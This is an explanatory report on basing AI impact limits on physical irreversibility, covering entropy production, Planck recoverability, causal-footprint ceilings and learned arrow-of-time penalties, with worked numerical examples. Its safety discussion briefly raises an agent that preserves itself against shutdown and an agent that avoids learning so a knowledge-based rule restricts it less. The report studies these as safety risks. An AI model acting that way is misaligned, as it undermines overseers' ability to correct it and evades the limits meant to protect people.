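# Physical irreversibility as a basis for limiting an AI agent's impact

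## What an impact limit is, and what physicists mean by irreversible

An impact limit either constrains how much an artificial agent may change the world or subtracts a penalty from its reward that grows with the change. AI safety researchers study such limits as a safeguard against badly written goals, because a robot with the wrong goal does less harm if it is allowed to change only a little. Defining "a little" is difficult because people usually judge the size of a change by what they care about, and a limit that depends on the designer having described those concerns correctly may fail exactly when the goal does. Physicists can define entropy, and can say when a change will not undo itself, without referring to what anyone wants, so some researchers hope to base the limit on physical irreversibility.

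### The penalised reward

Work on impact limits usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives for each action. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on the policy, and designers often leave things out. A reward that fails to express what its designer wanted is called misspecified.

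*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two household examples. In the first, a robot must cross a room as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer rewarded speed but forgot the vase, so the robot walks into it and breaks it. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require. In the second, the robot must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the robot could have avoided breaking the vase by taking slightly longer. A useful impact limit therefore has to stop the robot from breaking the vase while still letting it make the omelette.

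A flat prohibition cannot do both. If the rule is that the agent must never put its starting state out of reach, then, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the rule forbids the omelette however much the omelette is worth. They subtract a cost instead. At each time step *t* the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state with which sₜ₊₁ is compared, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how much that deviation counts relative to the reward.

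Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching B earns a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 1. The path through the vase takes four steps and scores 6, while the path around it takes six steps and scores 4, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase. Now let d be 1 for each broken object, counted once, and set β to 5. The short path then scores only 1, so the robot takes the detour, which still scores 4. If an omelette earns a reward of 50 and needs three eggs, the penalty is 15 and the robot still makes the omelette. Any β between 2 and 16 gives both results. With a smaller β the robot breaks the vase, and with a β of 17 or more it doesn't make the omelette.

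So the penalty cannot be entirely independent of the task, because whoever chooses β needs a rough idea of what the task is worth. A reward can also be wrong in size, not just in content. If the designer had mistakenly subtracted 10 per step, the detour would lower the total reward by an extra 20, and the agent would score higher by breaking the vase and taking the penalty of 5.

The deviation measure d, by contrast, can be reward-independent, which means that its definition refers neither to the task reward nor to human preferences. This is the main attraction of the approach, because such a d doesn't rely on the designer to list everything that needs protection. A designer who forgot to include the vase in the reward would probably also leave it off that list, so a d built from the list would fail along with the reward it was supposed to guard against.

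In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives a reason to expect that such a measure exists. He suggests that "impact on everything people care about", which is complicated and depends on human values, might have a simple upper bound in something like "impact on everything". An agent that keeps its impact on everything small also keeps its impact on what people care about small. His intuition is that aliens with quite different values, working on the same problem, could plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also regard as safe.

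But the obvious measures of "impact on everything" fail, as Yudkowsky shows. Counting the particles an action affects is useless, because every action affects all of them to some degree. For example, a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Adding up the expected displacement of all atoms also fails, because in a chaotic system like the atmosphere, a sneeze eventually rearranges an enormous number of them. Every plan has about the same drastic impact on either measure, so a penalty based on one of them would not change which plan the agent chooses.

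The designer needs a measure of impact that counts a broken vase but not a sneeze. Irreversibility looks promising because the air seems to return to its earlier state after a robot moves through it, while a broken vase stays broken.

### Entropy and the direction of processes

It seems odd that physics distinguishes reversible from irreversible changes, because the mechanical laws for individual particles work equally well forward and backward in time. Gas that escapes from a bottle does not go back in, yet if the velocity of every molecule were reversed at some instant, the gas would retrace its history without breaking any of those laws.

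The standard explanation goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, and Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, gives a compact version. A microstate is the full list of positions and momenta of all the particles. Nobody ever observes one. What people observe is a macrostate, a set of microstates treated as the same because they share chosen large-scale properties. For a gas, one can divide the box into cells and record roughly how many particles, and how much momentum and energy, each cell contains. The choice of which microstates to lump together is called coarse-graining. Entropy then measures how many microstates a macrostate contains:

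S = k ln W

where W is that number (for a classical gas, strictly a volume in the space of possible microstates), ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into the units of heat and temperature.

Macrostates differ enormously in how many microstates they contain. In a box of N particles, the microstates with every particle in the left half make up about 2⁻ᴺ of the total. With ten particles, that is one in 1,024. Lebowitz calls a system macroscopic when N is around 10²⁰ or more, and the fraction is then a decimal point followed by some thirty billion billion zeros. If a partition holds the gas on the left and someone removes it, nearly every microstate the gas could be in leads to the spread-out macrostate, and the entropy rises by N k ln 2. Some microstates would bring the gas back, but they are so rare that nobody will ever encounter one by chance.

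This is the second law of thermodynamics in its statistical form: the entropy of an isolated macroscopic system practically never decreases. The law is one-way because macrostates differ enormously in size and the system started in a small one, not because of the equations of motion. Boltzmann and later Richard Feynman concluded that the universe as a whole must have begun in a state of very low entropy.

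Entropy can fall in one place if it rises at least as much elsewhere, which is how a refrigerator works. Physicists therefore use entropy production, the total increase in entropy that a process causes in a system and its surroundings. Under the second law, its average is zero or positive.

For small or noisy systems there is a more revealing way to write the same quantity, and it is the one that tempts people to apply it to agents. Van den Broeck and Esposito (2014), in *Ensemble and Trajectory Thermodynamics*, prove that the entropy production along a single path is

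k ln [ P(path) / P̃(reversed path) ]

The numerator is the probability that the system follows the path. The denominator is the probability that it follows the same path backwards in a second experiment, which starts from the final distribution of states of the first and runs any outside driving in reverse. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

For example, a molecule in a liquid might have two shapes, A and B, and start in each with probability 0.5. During one time step, a molecule in A switches to B with probability 0.8, and a molecule in B switches to A with probability 0.2. After the step, the molecule is in B with probability 0.8 and in A with probability 0.2, so the backward experiment starts with those probabilities.

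| Path | Probability forwards | Probability of its reverse | Entropy production, in units of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ln 2.5 = +0.92 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ln 0.625 = −0.47 |
| A stays A | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | ln 2.5 = +0.92 |
| B stays B | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | ln 0.625 = −0.47 |

Individual paths can have negative values, but the average, weighted by the forward probabilities, is +0.22. Van den Broeck and Esposito show that this average can never be negative. If the molecule runs for another step from its new distribution, the forward and backward probabilities of a switch are both 0.16. The molecule is then at equilibrium, where it keeps changing shape but no longer produces entropy.

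The figure for the switch from A to B is the sum of two terms. The first is the log-ratio of the switching probabilities, ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. *Perspective* (Dieball and Godec, 2024), a review of irreversibility in coarsely observed systems, identifies this term with the entropy that flows into the surroundings, provided the model describes the physics properly. The second term, −0.47, is the change in the molecule's own entropy.

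The formula's logarithm is infinite when the reverse path has probability zero. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* when they applied the formula to neural network training, where a step often has no possible reverse. They had to add artificial noise to get a finite answer. In a simple model of a household where shards never become a vase, the formula also returns infinity, whether one vase breaks or a hundred.

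Thermodynamics also applies to information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit in surroundings at absolute temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

### One-way, dissipative, irrecoverable

This report has so far used "irreversible" in several senses, and physicists also use the word loosely. *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* (2023) attributes some of the confusion to different fields independently developing slightly different definitions. In *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2001), the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink distinguishes time-asymmetry, irrecoverability, and a sense common among physicists and chemists, in which a process is reversible if it happens so slowly that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout.

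A slightly different division is more useful for limiting an agent, because the proposals use the path formula and heat. A process is statistically one-way if its record is more probable forwards than backwards. It is dissipative if it increases the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. It is irrecoverable if no available process can restore the starting state.

Max Planck took irrecoverability to be the essence of the second law. Uffink (2006) formalizes this idea in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*. Suppose a process takes a system from state s₁ to s₂ while its environment goes from Z₁ to Z₂. The process is reversible in Planck's sense if and only if some other process leads from (s₂, Z₂) back to (s₁, Z₁). The second process need not retrace the steps of the first, but it must also restore the environment, including every tool and fuel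 tank used along the way.

On this strict reading, every dissipative process is irrecoverable, since putting everything back would require the total entropy to fall. But a process can be irrecoverable without being dissipative. A pulse of light sent into empty space produces no entropy as it travels, and the laws of optics allow the reverse process, in which the pulse arrives from the sky. The light is still irrecoverable, because nothing can overtake it and bring it back.

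One-way behaviour and dissipation can also each occur without the other. In a 1956 note, which *Nature* reprinted under the heading *50 YEARS AGO*, Karl Popper attacked the belief that all irreversible mechanical processes involve an increase of entropy. If a film of rings spreading from a stone dropped into a still pond is run backwards, it shows rings closing in on the centre, which would take a vast number of perfectly coordinated wave-makers around the shore. Friction warms a real pond very slightly, but the reversed film would look just as wrong without it. Dieball and Godec describe a subtler case, in which an observer records only which of a few marked spots a particle touched last. This record can be one-way even if the particle is in perfect equilibrium, because reading the record backwards is not the same as recording the backward motion.

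A system can dissipate energy without visibly moving. When an electric motor stalls, a film of its motionless shaft looks the same in both directions, even though the windings are getting hot. *A microscopic heat engine with many hidden variables* (2026) argues that, for very small engines, zero average motion in the visible part is a much weaker condition than reversibility, since hidden parts may still be circulating and dissipating energy.

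A process that runs in only one direction can still return to its starting state. The hands of a clock only move clockwise, but they return to the same position every twelve hours. The clock's spring has unwound a little by then, and Planck would count that as a change.

The path formula also works on records that have nothing to do with heat. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, fitted a random process to figures on democracy, inequality and income in 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, then computed the log-ratio for the histories that occurred. On average the histories were one-way. At the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic the yearly average turned negative, meaning that the changes ran against the usual direction. A penalty proportional to this number would have become a reward at the start of the pandemic.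 In a longer data set, the average for the region around Rome was close to zero over a period of more than two thousand years that included the transition from republic to empire, because large positive and negative stretches nearly cancelled. Bae and colleagues say explicitly that the measure describes direction in time and does not judge whether that direction is good or bad.

Planck's sense seems closest to what people fear from a careless agent, but the word "available" in it can be read in several ways. Uffink distinguishes what a theory allows, what the actual world contains the means to do, and what humans can do. Planck meant the actual world, including devices nobody has invented yet. James Clerk Maxwell leaned towards human abilities, since he thought that a being able to follow and seize every molecule would have no notion of dissipated energy. If a limit on an agent's impact takes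 "available" to mean available to the agent, fewer of a more capable agent's actions may count as irrecoverable, and it may therefore receive a smaller penalty for the same conduct.

The demand for complete recovery is also a problem. A robot that crosses a room and comes back has warmed the air and drained its battery, so by Planck's standard every robot that moves does something irrecoverable, which is the sneeze problem again. The natural repair is to require only that certain things be restored, such as an intact vase, the robot's position and the battery's charge. A process can then dissipate energy and still be recoverable. Uffink mentions an electrical condenser that discharges slowly through a resistor, which is irreversible in Planck's sense because the heat has gone into the surroundings. Anyone with a power supply can recharge the condenser, so the process is recoverable if only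 the condenser counts. But someone has to decide what counts, which raises the question of whether being one-way, dissipative or irrecoverable can fix a limit on what an agent may do without asking what people value.

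## Limiting an agent by the energy it moves and the entropy it produces

Entropy production looks like the easiest quantity to start with, because it has a unit and an established method of calculation. A designer could give an agent a budget in joules per kelvin and stop or penalize it once the processes it causes have produced that much entropy.

Such a budget doesn't require a list of objects, because the vase consists of matter and energy like everything else in the room. Entropy also adds up across systems, so one budget covers both a kitchen and a river, and nobody has to decide how much damage to the river equals a ruined kitchen.

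Many imagined catastrophes also produce a great deal of entropy. A household robot that draws 100 watts for an hour turns 360,000 joules of electricity into heat, which produces 1,200 joules per kelvin of entropy at room temperature (about 300 kelvin). A one-megaton nuclear explosion releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. Once everything has cooled back to room temperature, the explosion has produced roughly 1.4 × 10¹³ joules per kelvin, more than ten billion times as much as the robot. A cap between these two amounts allows the robot to work and rules out the explosion, even if the designer never considered that danger.

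The budget also works in the sneeze example, where counting displaced atoms failed. A sneeze eventually changes where and when storms occur, but on average the world produces about as much entropy with the sneeze as without it.

### From possible changes to a single number

The entropies of separate systems add up, which is surprising because two systems, such as a kitchen and a river, may have nothing to do with each other. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1997) derives entropy without mentioning molecules, heat or temperature. It starts from the question of which states can turn into which others, which also matters to anyone trying to limit an agent. The derivation shows what an entropy budget assumes.

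Lieb and Yngvason call a state Y adiabatically accessible from a state X, written X ≺ Y, if some process can change X into Y with no other lasting effect on the world than raising or lowering a weight. The weight stands for any source or store of mechanical energy. The process may use machinery, other substances or a clever scientist who changes the plan during the experiment, provided that all of these end in the state in which they began. It may also be violent, and their example is a gorilla jumping up and down on the system. Like Planck's definition of reversibility, this definition does not depend on the route taken.

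For example, Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, consider a pound of hydrogen behind a piston. If someone lets go of the piston, the gas expands explosively and then settles. A falling weight can push the piston back, but the gas then holds more energy than at the start. Removing the surplus would warm something else, which would leave a trace. So the expanded state is accessible from the compressed one, but not the other way round.

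They then assume six things about accessibility:

- Every state is accessible from itself.
- If X can turn into Y and Y can turn into Z, then X can turn into Z.
- If X can turn into X′ and Y can turn into Y′, then the two systems side by side can make both changes.
- If X can turn into Y, then half or twice as much of X can turn into half or twice as much of Y.
- Dividing a system into two parts in the same condition, or putting the parts back together, makes no difference.
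- If X can turn into Y with the help of an arbitrarily small change in something else, then X can turn into Y without help. A grain of dust never decides what is possible.

These are hard to object to, but Lieb and Yngvason also need the comparison hypothesis, which holds for a set of states if, for any two of them, at least one is accessible from the other. It can hold only among states with the same chemical elements in the same amounts. Two grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen are comparable with 18 grams of water but not with 11 grams, and lead is not comparable with gold.

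With comparability in place, they can construct entropy. They pick a reference state X₀, a second reference state X₁ that is accessible from X₀ but not the reverse, and define the entropy of any state X in between as

S(X) = the largest λ for which ((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X

S(X) is the largest fraction of the material that can start in state X₁, with the rest in X₀, and still all end up in state X. For example, let X₀ be a kilogram of copper at 200 kelvin and X₁ the same kilogram at 800 kelvin, and assume for simplicity that copper's heat capacity is constant. If half the copper starts hot and half starts cold, an ideal engine running between the halves can bring both to exactly 400 kelvin, using the energy it extracts to lift the weight. If more than half starts hot, even an ideal engine leaves the copper above 400 kelvin, and no permitted process can then cool it. The entropy of the kilogram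 at 400 kelvin is therefore 0.5 on this scale.

According to the theorem, X ≺ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). The function S is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and one can calibrate it so that the entropies of unrelated systems add up. The sum determines which changes two interacting systems can make together, however complicated the interaction.

That is close to what the designer of an impact limit wants. If S rises between two comparable states, no permitted process leads back, and a designer who knows S can tell this without searching through the processes.

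### States that cannot reach each other

Uffink points out that the comparison hypothesis has a lower status than the axioms because it characterises a particular kind of system. Lieb and Yngvason derive it for "simple" systems and their combinations, using nine further axioms. A typical simple system is a fluid in equilibrium, whose state consists of an energy and a volume.

Most of the world is not in equilibrium. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) consider it highly implausible that comparability holds in general for non-equilibrium states, and they doubt that an exploding bomb has a meaningful entropy. The theory can still compare the equilibrium states before and long after the explosion, but an agent's overseer would probably want a measurement before the later equilibrium is reached.

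Their example of a failure is two identical pieces of copper joined by a thin layer that conducts heat. The only permitted operations are rubbing a piece, which warms it, and letting heat flow through the layer. A pair at 200 and 400 kelvin cannot become a pair at 250 and 250, because the first pair contains more energy and neither operation removes any. The second pair cannot become the first, because neither operation can cool a piece below 250 kelvin when both start there. Since neither state can reach the other, no number can rank them in the way the theorem requires.

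If an ideal engine can also run between the pieces while they are apart, it can bring the uneven pair to a common temperature of about 283 kelvin. Run in reverse, it can take two pieces at 283 kelvin to 200 and 400 kelvin. The even pair can therefore reach the uneven one after all, by first warming to 283 kelvin. Adding the engine affects which states are comparable and which changes are irreversible, even though the copper is the same.

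Without comparability, Lieb and Yngvason's construction gives two numbers instead of one. The lower entropy S₋ of a state is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state that can turn into it. The upper entropy S₊ is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state that it can turn into. For the uneven pair without the engine, these are ln 200 and ln 300, or about 5.30 and 5.70, and the even pair's 5.52 lies between them. An auditor can still sometimes tell from these two numbers whether an agent's change can be reversed. If either number has risen, no permitted process leads back to the earlier state. If the upper entropy now is no higher than the lower entropy was before, some permitted process does. In all other cases, the auditor can't tell from the numbers alone.

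Lieb and Yngvason (2014), in *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems*, show how an ordinary system could serve as an "entropy meter" for things that have no smaller copies, such as stars. The meter works by changing the state of whatever it measures, which they concede is not an option for the sun. They also have to assume comparability again for the meter to give a single reading.

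Suppose a robot might break either the vase or the lamp, and nobody can mend them. The room with only the vase broken cannot turn into the room with only the lamp broken, or the reverse, so the two states are incomparable. Households have many such states. A designer can still invent a score that never falls, for example by counting broken objects, or by counting a broken lamp as ten broken vases. These two scores rank the accidents differently, and knowing which states can turn into which gives no reason to prefer either score.

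A physicist could reply that the rooms are comparable if the tools include a furnace, since someone could melt the shards and remake the vase. An engineer can also calculate the entropy of either room fairly accurately, because each small piece of it is close to equilibrium. But this entropy has very little to do with breakage. A one-kilogram vase that falls one metre turns about 10 joules into heat. If the robot draws 100 watts and each step takes a second, the two extra steps to go around the vase use 200 joules. A penalty on entropy production would therefore favour breaking the vase over going around it.

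So the designer has to choose what "accessible" covers. If it covers everything that thermodynamics allows, a single entropy exists, but breaking the vase barely changes it. If it covers only what the people in the house can do, breaking the vase counts as irreversible, but there is generally no single number to put in the budget.

### Counting what an agent sets off

The obvious fix is to measure the consequences of the agent's actions instead of the heat the agent itself produces. Flipping one bit can start a large automated process, and a little catalyst can start a reaction in a whole tank. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) gives examples like these as the reason for measuring an agent's causal footprint, the dissipation downstream of its actions.

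The calculation starts from a boundary around the agent, through which everything it does to the world must pass. Nothing travels faster than light, so at time t the agent can have affected only the region Ω(t) that light from the boundary could have reached. Fagan assigns to each point of this region a density of "structural potential", a generalised form of free energy, which is energy that can still do work. Water behind a dam has it, and so does unburnt coal. If σ is the rate at which this potential irreversibly degrades, the total over a period T is

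W_enabled = ∫₀ᵀ ∫_Ω(t) σ d³r dt

This total includes all the traffic, forest fires and sunshine in the region, most of which the agent had nothing to do with. Fagan therefore repeats the calculation for a world with the same history in which the agent is a passive object and nothing flows through its boundary. The footprint is the difference:

W_causal = W_enabled(actual) − W_enabled(passive)

Nothing the agent does can overtake the edge of the region, so whatever crosses that edge is the same in both worlds and cancels. Conservation of energy then gives a simpler form:

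W_causal = W_port − (ΔA_actual − ΔA_passive)

Here W_port is the energy that the agent puts into the world, and ΔA is the change in the total potential stored outside it.

Suppose an agent sends a one-joule signal that opens the gates of a dam, and the reservoir loses 10¹² joules of potential energy. In the passive world the gates stay shut, so the footprint is 10¹² joules plus one. If a timer would have opened the gates anyway, the reservoir empties in both worlds and the footprint is one joule. If the agent uses 100 joules to charge a battery, which stores 90 of them, its footprint is 10 joules. These answers all seem right, and an ordinary energy meter on the agent would not have counted the energy released from the reservoir.

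But the footprint covers everything the agent causes, including what its owner asked for. Fagan adds a projection operator to extract the part that serves the goal. An impact limit needs the remaining part, so it needs the same operator. Someone who knows the task has to specify how to separate the two parts, because physics gives only the total.

Fagan also proposes two ceilings. One limits the rate at which the footprint grows, and the other limits the rate at which the agent processes information irreversibly:

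dW_causal/dt ≤ P_max

dI_irr/dt ≤ İ_max

Processing information irreversibly means merging states that used to be distinct, as in erasing a memory. Fagan defines an agent's intelligence as the ratio W_causal/I_irr, the work it does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The separate ceilings are there because a system with a modest ratio could still be destabilising if it operated on a huge scale.

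Fagan gives no values for the ceilings. A ceiling on a rate also does not limit the total, so an agent that stays under one megawatt can still release 3 × 10¹³ joules in a year, about as much as 7,500 tonnes of TNT.

A programmer could not install these ceilings either. Fagan writes that they are "not proposed as software-level enforcement mechanisms". They describe the conditions under which intelligent systems can remain stable and compatible with one another, and much of that stability is the agent's own. Fagan proposes that a system which lets its internal structure decay must expend resources to rebuild it, so efficiency over long periods favours systems that preserve themselves. This is a concern for anyone who wants to be able to switch such a system off. Fagan acknowledges that the harder safety problem is a capable system that preserves itself indefinitely, and in that case relies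 on mutually beneficial coupling with other systems to limit its throughput.

Anyone who tried to enforce the information ceiling by measuring heat would also have to decide what counts as part of the agent. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove that an agent supplied with blank memory from outside can record any number of bits about its surroundings with arbitrarily little dissipation. For each bit, it flips a blank memory cell if the bit is 1 and leaves the cell alone if the bit is 0. This step is logically reversible, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat. The principle does set a minimum for blanking the memory, but that heat may have been released in another building. Even without this loophole, Landauer's minimum is so small that one joule at room temperature would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A heat limit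 loose enough to let any present-day computer run would put almost no limit on what a more efficient machine could compute.

Takahashi and Hayashi also distinguish energy consumption from dissipation. When a robot charges a battery or lifts a piano, some of the energy it draws is stored and has not yet become heat. A cap on energy consumption therefore differs from a cap on entropy production, and a figure for either means little without a stated system boundary, coarse-graining and time period.

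Several other recent works set energy-based limits on AI, though most are not meant to prevent side effects. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses limits on energy and power to bound how much information a system can store and how fast it can process it. This constrains how far a system can improve itself, but a system well below the bound could still open the dam. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) posits an upper limit on the Earth's total rate of energy dissipation, beyond which ecological collapse becomes irreversible. This limit applies to a whole civilisation and does not determine a particular agent's share.

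*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) comes closer to an impact limit with a measure it calls decision-energy density. For each decision-maker in a system, this measure multiplies the number of decisions made per unit of time by their average impact and by the number of places that carry them out. It can therefore distinguish a decision-maker that makes one important decision a week from one that makes thousands of middling decisions a minute across a global network. However, it is not a physical energy, and calculating it requires an existing way to measure impact, since impact is one of the factors.

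### Energy that the agent knows it will affect

Donald Hobson suggested a simpler rule in the comments on *Reversible changes* (2019), Stuart_Armstrong's post about whether kicking over a bucket of water is reversible. Under this rule, an agent should not "knowably affect large amounts of energy". The rule needs no theory of entropy, and it depends mostly on the word "knowably".

Hobson's rule allows an agent to reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, because although the order of the cards may have enormous consequences, the agent cannot tell which order will lead to what. The agent may also move around freely, because its movements are as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if it calculates that a particular twitch of its elbow would cause a hurricane, it must avoid that twitch. The rule also forbids it to release a nanobot that would consume the Earth, or to hack into nuclear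 weapons and set them off, because each of these would push a large amount of energy in a predictable direction.

One way to make this precise is to compare the agent's forecasts with and without the action. Suppose the agent expects a hurricane this month with probability 0.1. An idle movement leaves the forecast at 0.1, so the expected difference in energy is zero, even though the movement may in fact determine whether a hurricane forms. A twitch calculated to cause a hurricane raises the probability to 1, so the expected difference is 90% of a hurricane's energy. This solves the sneeze problem without requiring a judgment about whether hurricanes are bad.

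The idea of cognitive work replaces energy with information. On this view, cognitive work is any directed change in the world's information content that would be unlikely to happen by chance. A boulder at the top of a hill is only a collection of atoms, but its position means it could do damage. Similarly, the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that fix its behaviour) are only bits, but their arrangement would almost never arise by chance. Data centres would then be power stations for cognitive work. People can live only within a certain range of temperatures, and they might also cope only with a certain range of complexity and speed in their surroundings.

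This would be attractive as an impact limit because it does not depend on joules, but it lacks a mathematical model that would let anyone set a budget. Bits can be counted in simple cases. If a student thinks four answers to a chemistry question are equally likely, and a model's advice rules out two of them, the student's uncertainty has fallen by one bit. But one bit can also be the difference between launching a missile and not launching it, so the number of bits does not measure impact. The effort that goes into a model does not measure what it can do either. Training a model on labels from a cryptographic random number generator may take as much optimisation as training it on text, yet the resulting model is useless. Defenders of the idea answer that work also requires a chain of connections between the model and what it is meant to affect. That is plausible, but it means that the impact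 depends on those connections and not on the model alone.

### Triggers, smelters and the world without the agent

The energy limits give different results in particular cases. For example, a limit of one gigajoule per day could apply to the energy an agent consumes itself, to its footprint, or to the energy it knowably affects.

| Case | Own consumption | Footprint | Knowably affected |
|---|---|---|---|
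| A keystroke empties a reservoir onto a town | Allows | Blocks | Blocks, if the agent knows what the key does |
| A smelter makes a tonne of aluminium to order | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A calculated nudge steers a hurricane from an empty coast to a crowded one | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| A command shuts down a country's power stations | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| A sneeze changes next month's weather | Allows | Depends on the averaging | Allows |

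The standard objection to limiting an agent by its own energy use is that a keystroke can open a dam. Both of the other limits cover this case, but only because the water behind the dam holds a lot of energy. They would count almost nothing if a keystroke erased the only copy of an archive or a forged letter ended a friendship.

Fagan's limit on the footprint would not stop an agent from diverting a hurricane from one coast to another, because the storm dissipates about the same amount of energy on either coast and the footprint is close to zero. Nor would it stop an agent from shutting down power stations. Their coal stays unburnt, so the world with the agent dissipates less energy than the world without it, and the footprint is negative. Fagan sets an upper limit on the footprint but no lower one. A designer could limit the absolute value instead, but that would also stop an agent from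 putting out a forest fire.

Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 50 gigajoules, which is also the energy of 12 tonnes of TNT. An energy limit high enough to permit the aluminium therefore also permits an explosion of that size. Giving each task its own allowance avoids this problem, but someone has to know how much energy aluminium needs and be willing to trust the agent with that much. Fagan's goal projection would set these allowances, but only after someone has specified the goal.

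The limits also differ in how much anyone has to know about the world without the agent. A cap on the agent's own consumption requires only an electricity meter, and a fuse can enforce it, which is an advantage over everything else in this area. The footprint requires the most knowledge. The Earth turns about 10²² joules of sunlight into heat every day, so the reservoir's 10¹² joules are one part in ten billion, too little to find by measuring the total and subtracting. Someone would have to trace the consequences through a model. The sneeze problem also returns, because two runs of the model that differ by a single sneeze will have different storms after a few weeks. Averaging over many runs, as Fagan does when defining goal-directed work, removes most of this noise, but the model must still correctly predict what would have happened without the agent.

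Hobson's rule replaces that world with the agent's own forecast, which is much easier to obtain, but the limit then depends on what the agent knows. If two agents press the same button and flood the same town, only the one that had read the button's label has broken the rule. The rule also gives an agent a reason not to read labels, because what it learns could restrict what it may do. Hobson assumes that the agent values information sensibly, but remaining ignorant may be sensible for an agent that collects more reward that way.

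## Learning from experience which changes only go one way

A broken vase hardly shows up in an energy budget, but anyone who watches a video of the accident can tell whether it is running forwards. Shards that fly together into a vase look wrong because nobody has seen that happen. Researchers could detect irreversible changes in a similar way, by recording an agent acting in its world, training a model on the order of events, and looking for changes that only go one way. The recording already contains the correct order, so nobody has to label anything as damage or know the physics of how a vase breaks.

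Such a model learns which changes are statistically one-way, so its usefulness for limiting an agent's impact depends on how closely those changes match the irrecoverable ones.

### A number that tends to rise

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, look for a function h that gives every state a number, chosen so that the number tends to rise as time passes. They call it the h-potential. If rooms with more broken vases tend to come later in the recordings, they should get higher numbers. The h-potential is the function that maximises

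E[h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] − λ · C(h)

The first term is the average rise in h per recorded step. Multiplying h by a million would make this term a million times larger, so the second term subtracts a penalty C for large values, and λ sets its weight.

With a small number of states and a cost based on the squares of the values, the solution is simple:

h(s) = [P_end(s) − P_start(s)] / λ

P_start(s) and P_end(s) are the probabilities that the world is in state s at the start and end of the recording. For example, the molecule used earlier to illustrate entropy production is one of the two-state chains that Rahaman and colleagues solve. It starts in each shape with probability 0.5 and ends in A with probability 0.2 and in B with probability 0.8. If λ is 1, h(A) = −0.3 and h(B) = 0.3.

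The difference between two states is their directed reachability:

η(s → s′) = h(s′) − h(s)

For the molecule, η(A → B) is 0.6 and η(B → A) is −0.6. If the molecule switched in either direction with probability 0.5, both values would be zero. If it always ended up in B and never left, η(A → B) would be 1, the highest value possible in this example.

If the recording starts after the molecule has settled into equilibrium, the start and end probabilities are equal and h is zero everywhere. Entropy production is also zero in this case, but the two can differ. Suppose a wheel has three positions and each step turns it clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. If it is equally likely to start in any position, the path formula gives an average entropy production of 1.76k per step, while h is zero, because h can't keep rising around the circle and still return to its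 starting value. A zero h is convenient for an impact limit, since a turning wheel hasn't damaged anything.

η depends on the designer's choice of C as well as on the world. In a chain where state 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4, the simple formula gives values of h proportional to −1, 0, 0 and 1, so h does not change at the middle step. Rahaman and colleagues therefore add a cost for changes in h along the way, which can make h rise by the same amount at each step. But if this cost dominates, then in the two-state chain η is five times as large for a switch that happens with probability 0.6 as for one that always happens. They avoid this by keeping enough of the original cost.

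To limit an agent, they subtract a penalty from its reward:

r̂ₜ = rₜ − β · max{η(sₜ₋₁ → sₜ), 0}

The agent is penalized for steps that go with the arrow of time and gets no extra reward for steps against it. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty doesn't require working out what state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

### What the h-potential detects

Rahaman and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room of 7 by 7 squares, where each square had an even chance of holding a vase. An agent moved at random and broke any vase it walked into. They trained a neural network to represent h on 4,096 recordings of 128 steps each. The value of h stayed level while the agent walked around, but jumped by roughly the same amount whenever the agent broke a vase. It therefore tracked the number of broken vases, so breaking a hundred would raise it about a hundred times as much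 as breaking one, whereas the path formula gives the same result in both cases.

They then trained an agent to reach a goal within 30 steps, with a penalty of 4 for any step whose η exceeded a threshold. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty but also reached the goal less often. They hadn't made sure that every goal could be reached without breaking a vase, so the penalty may have been working as intended in some of these failures.

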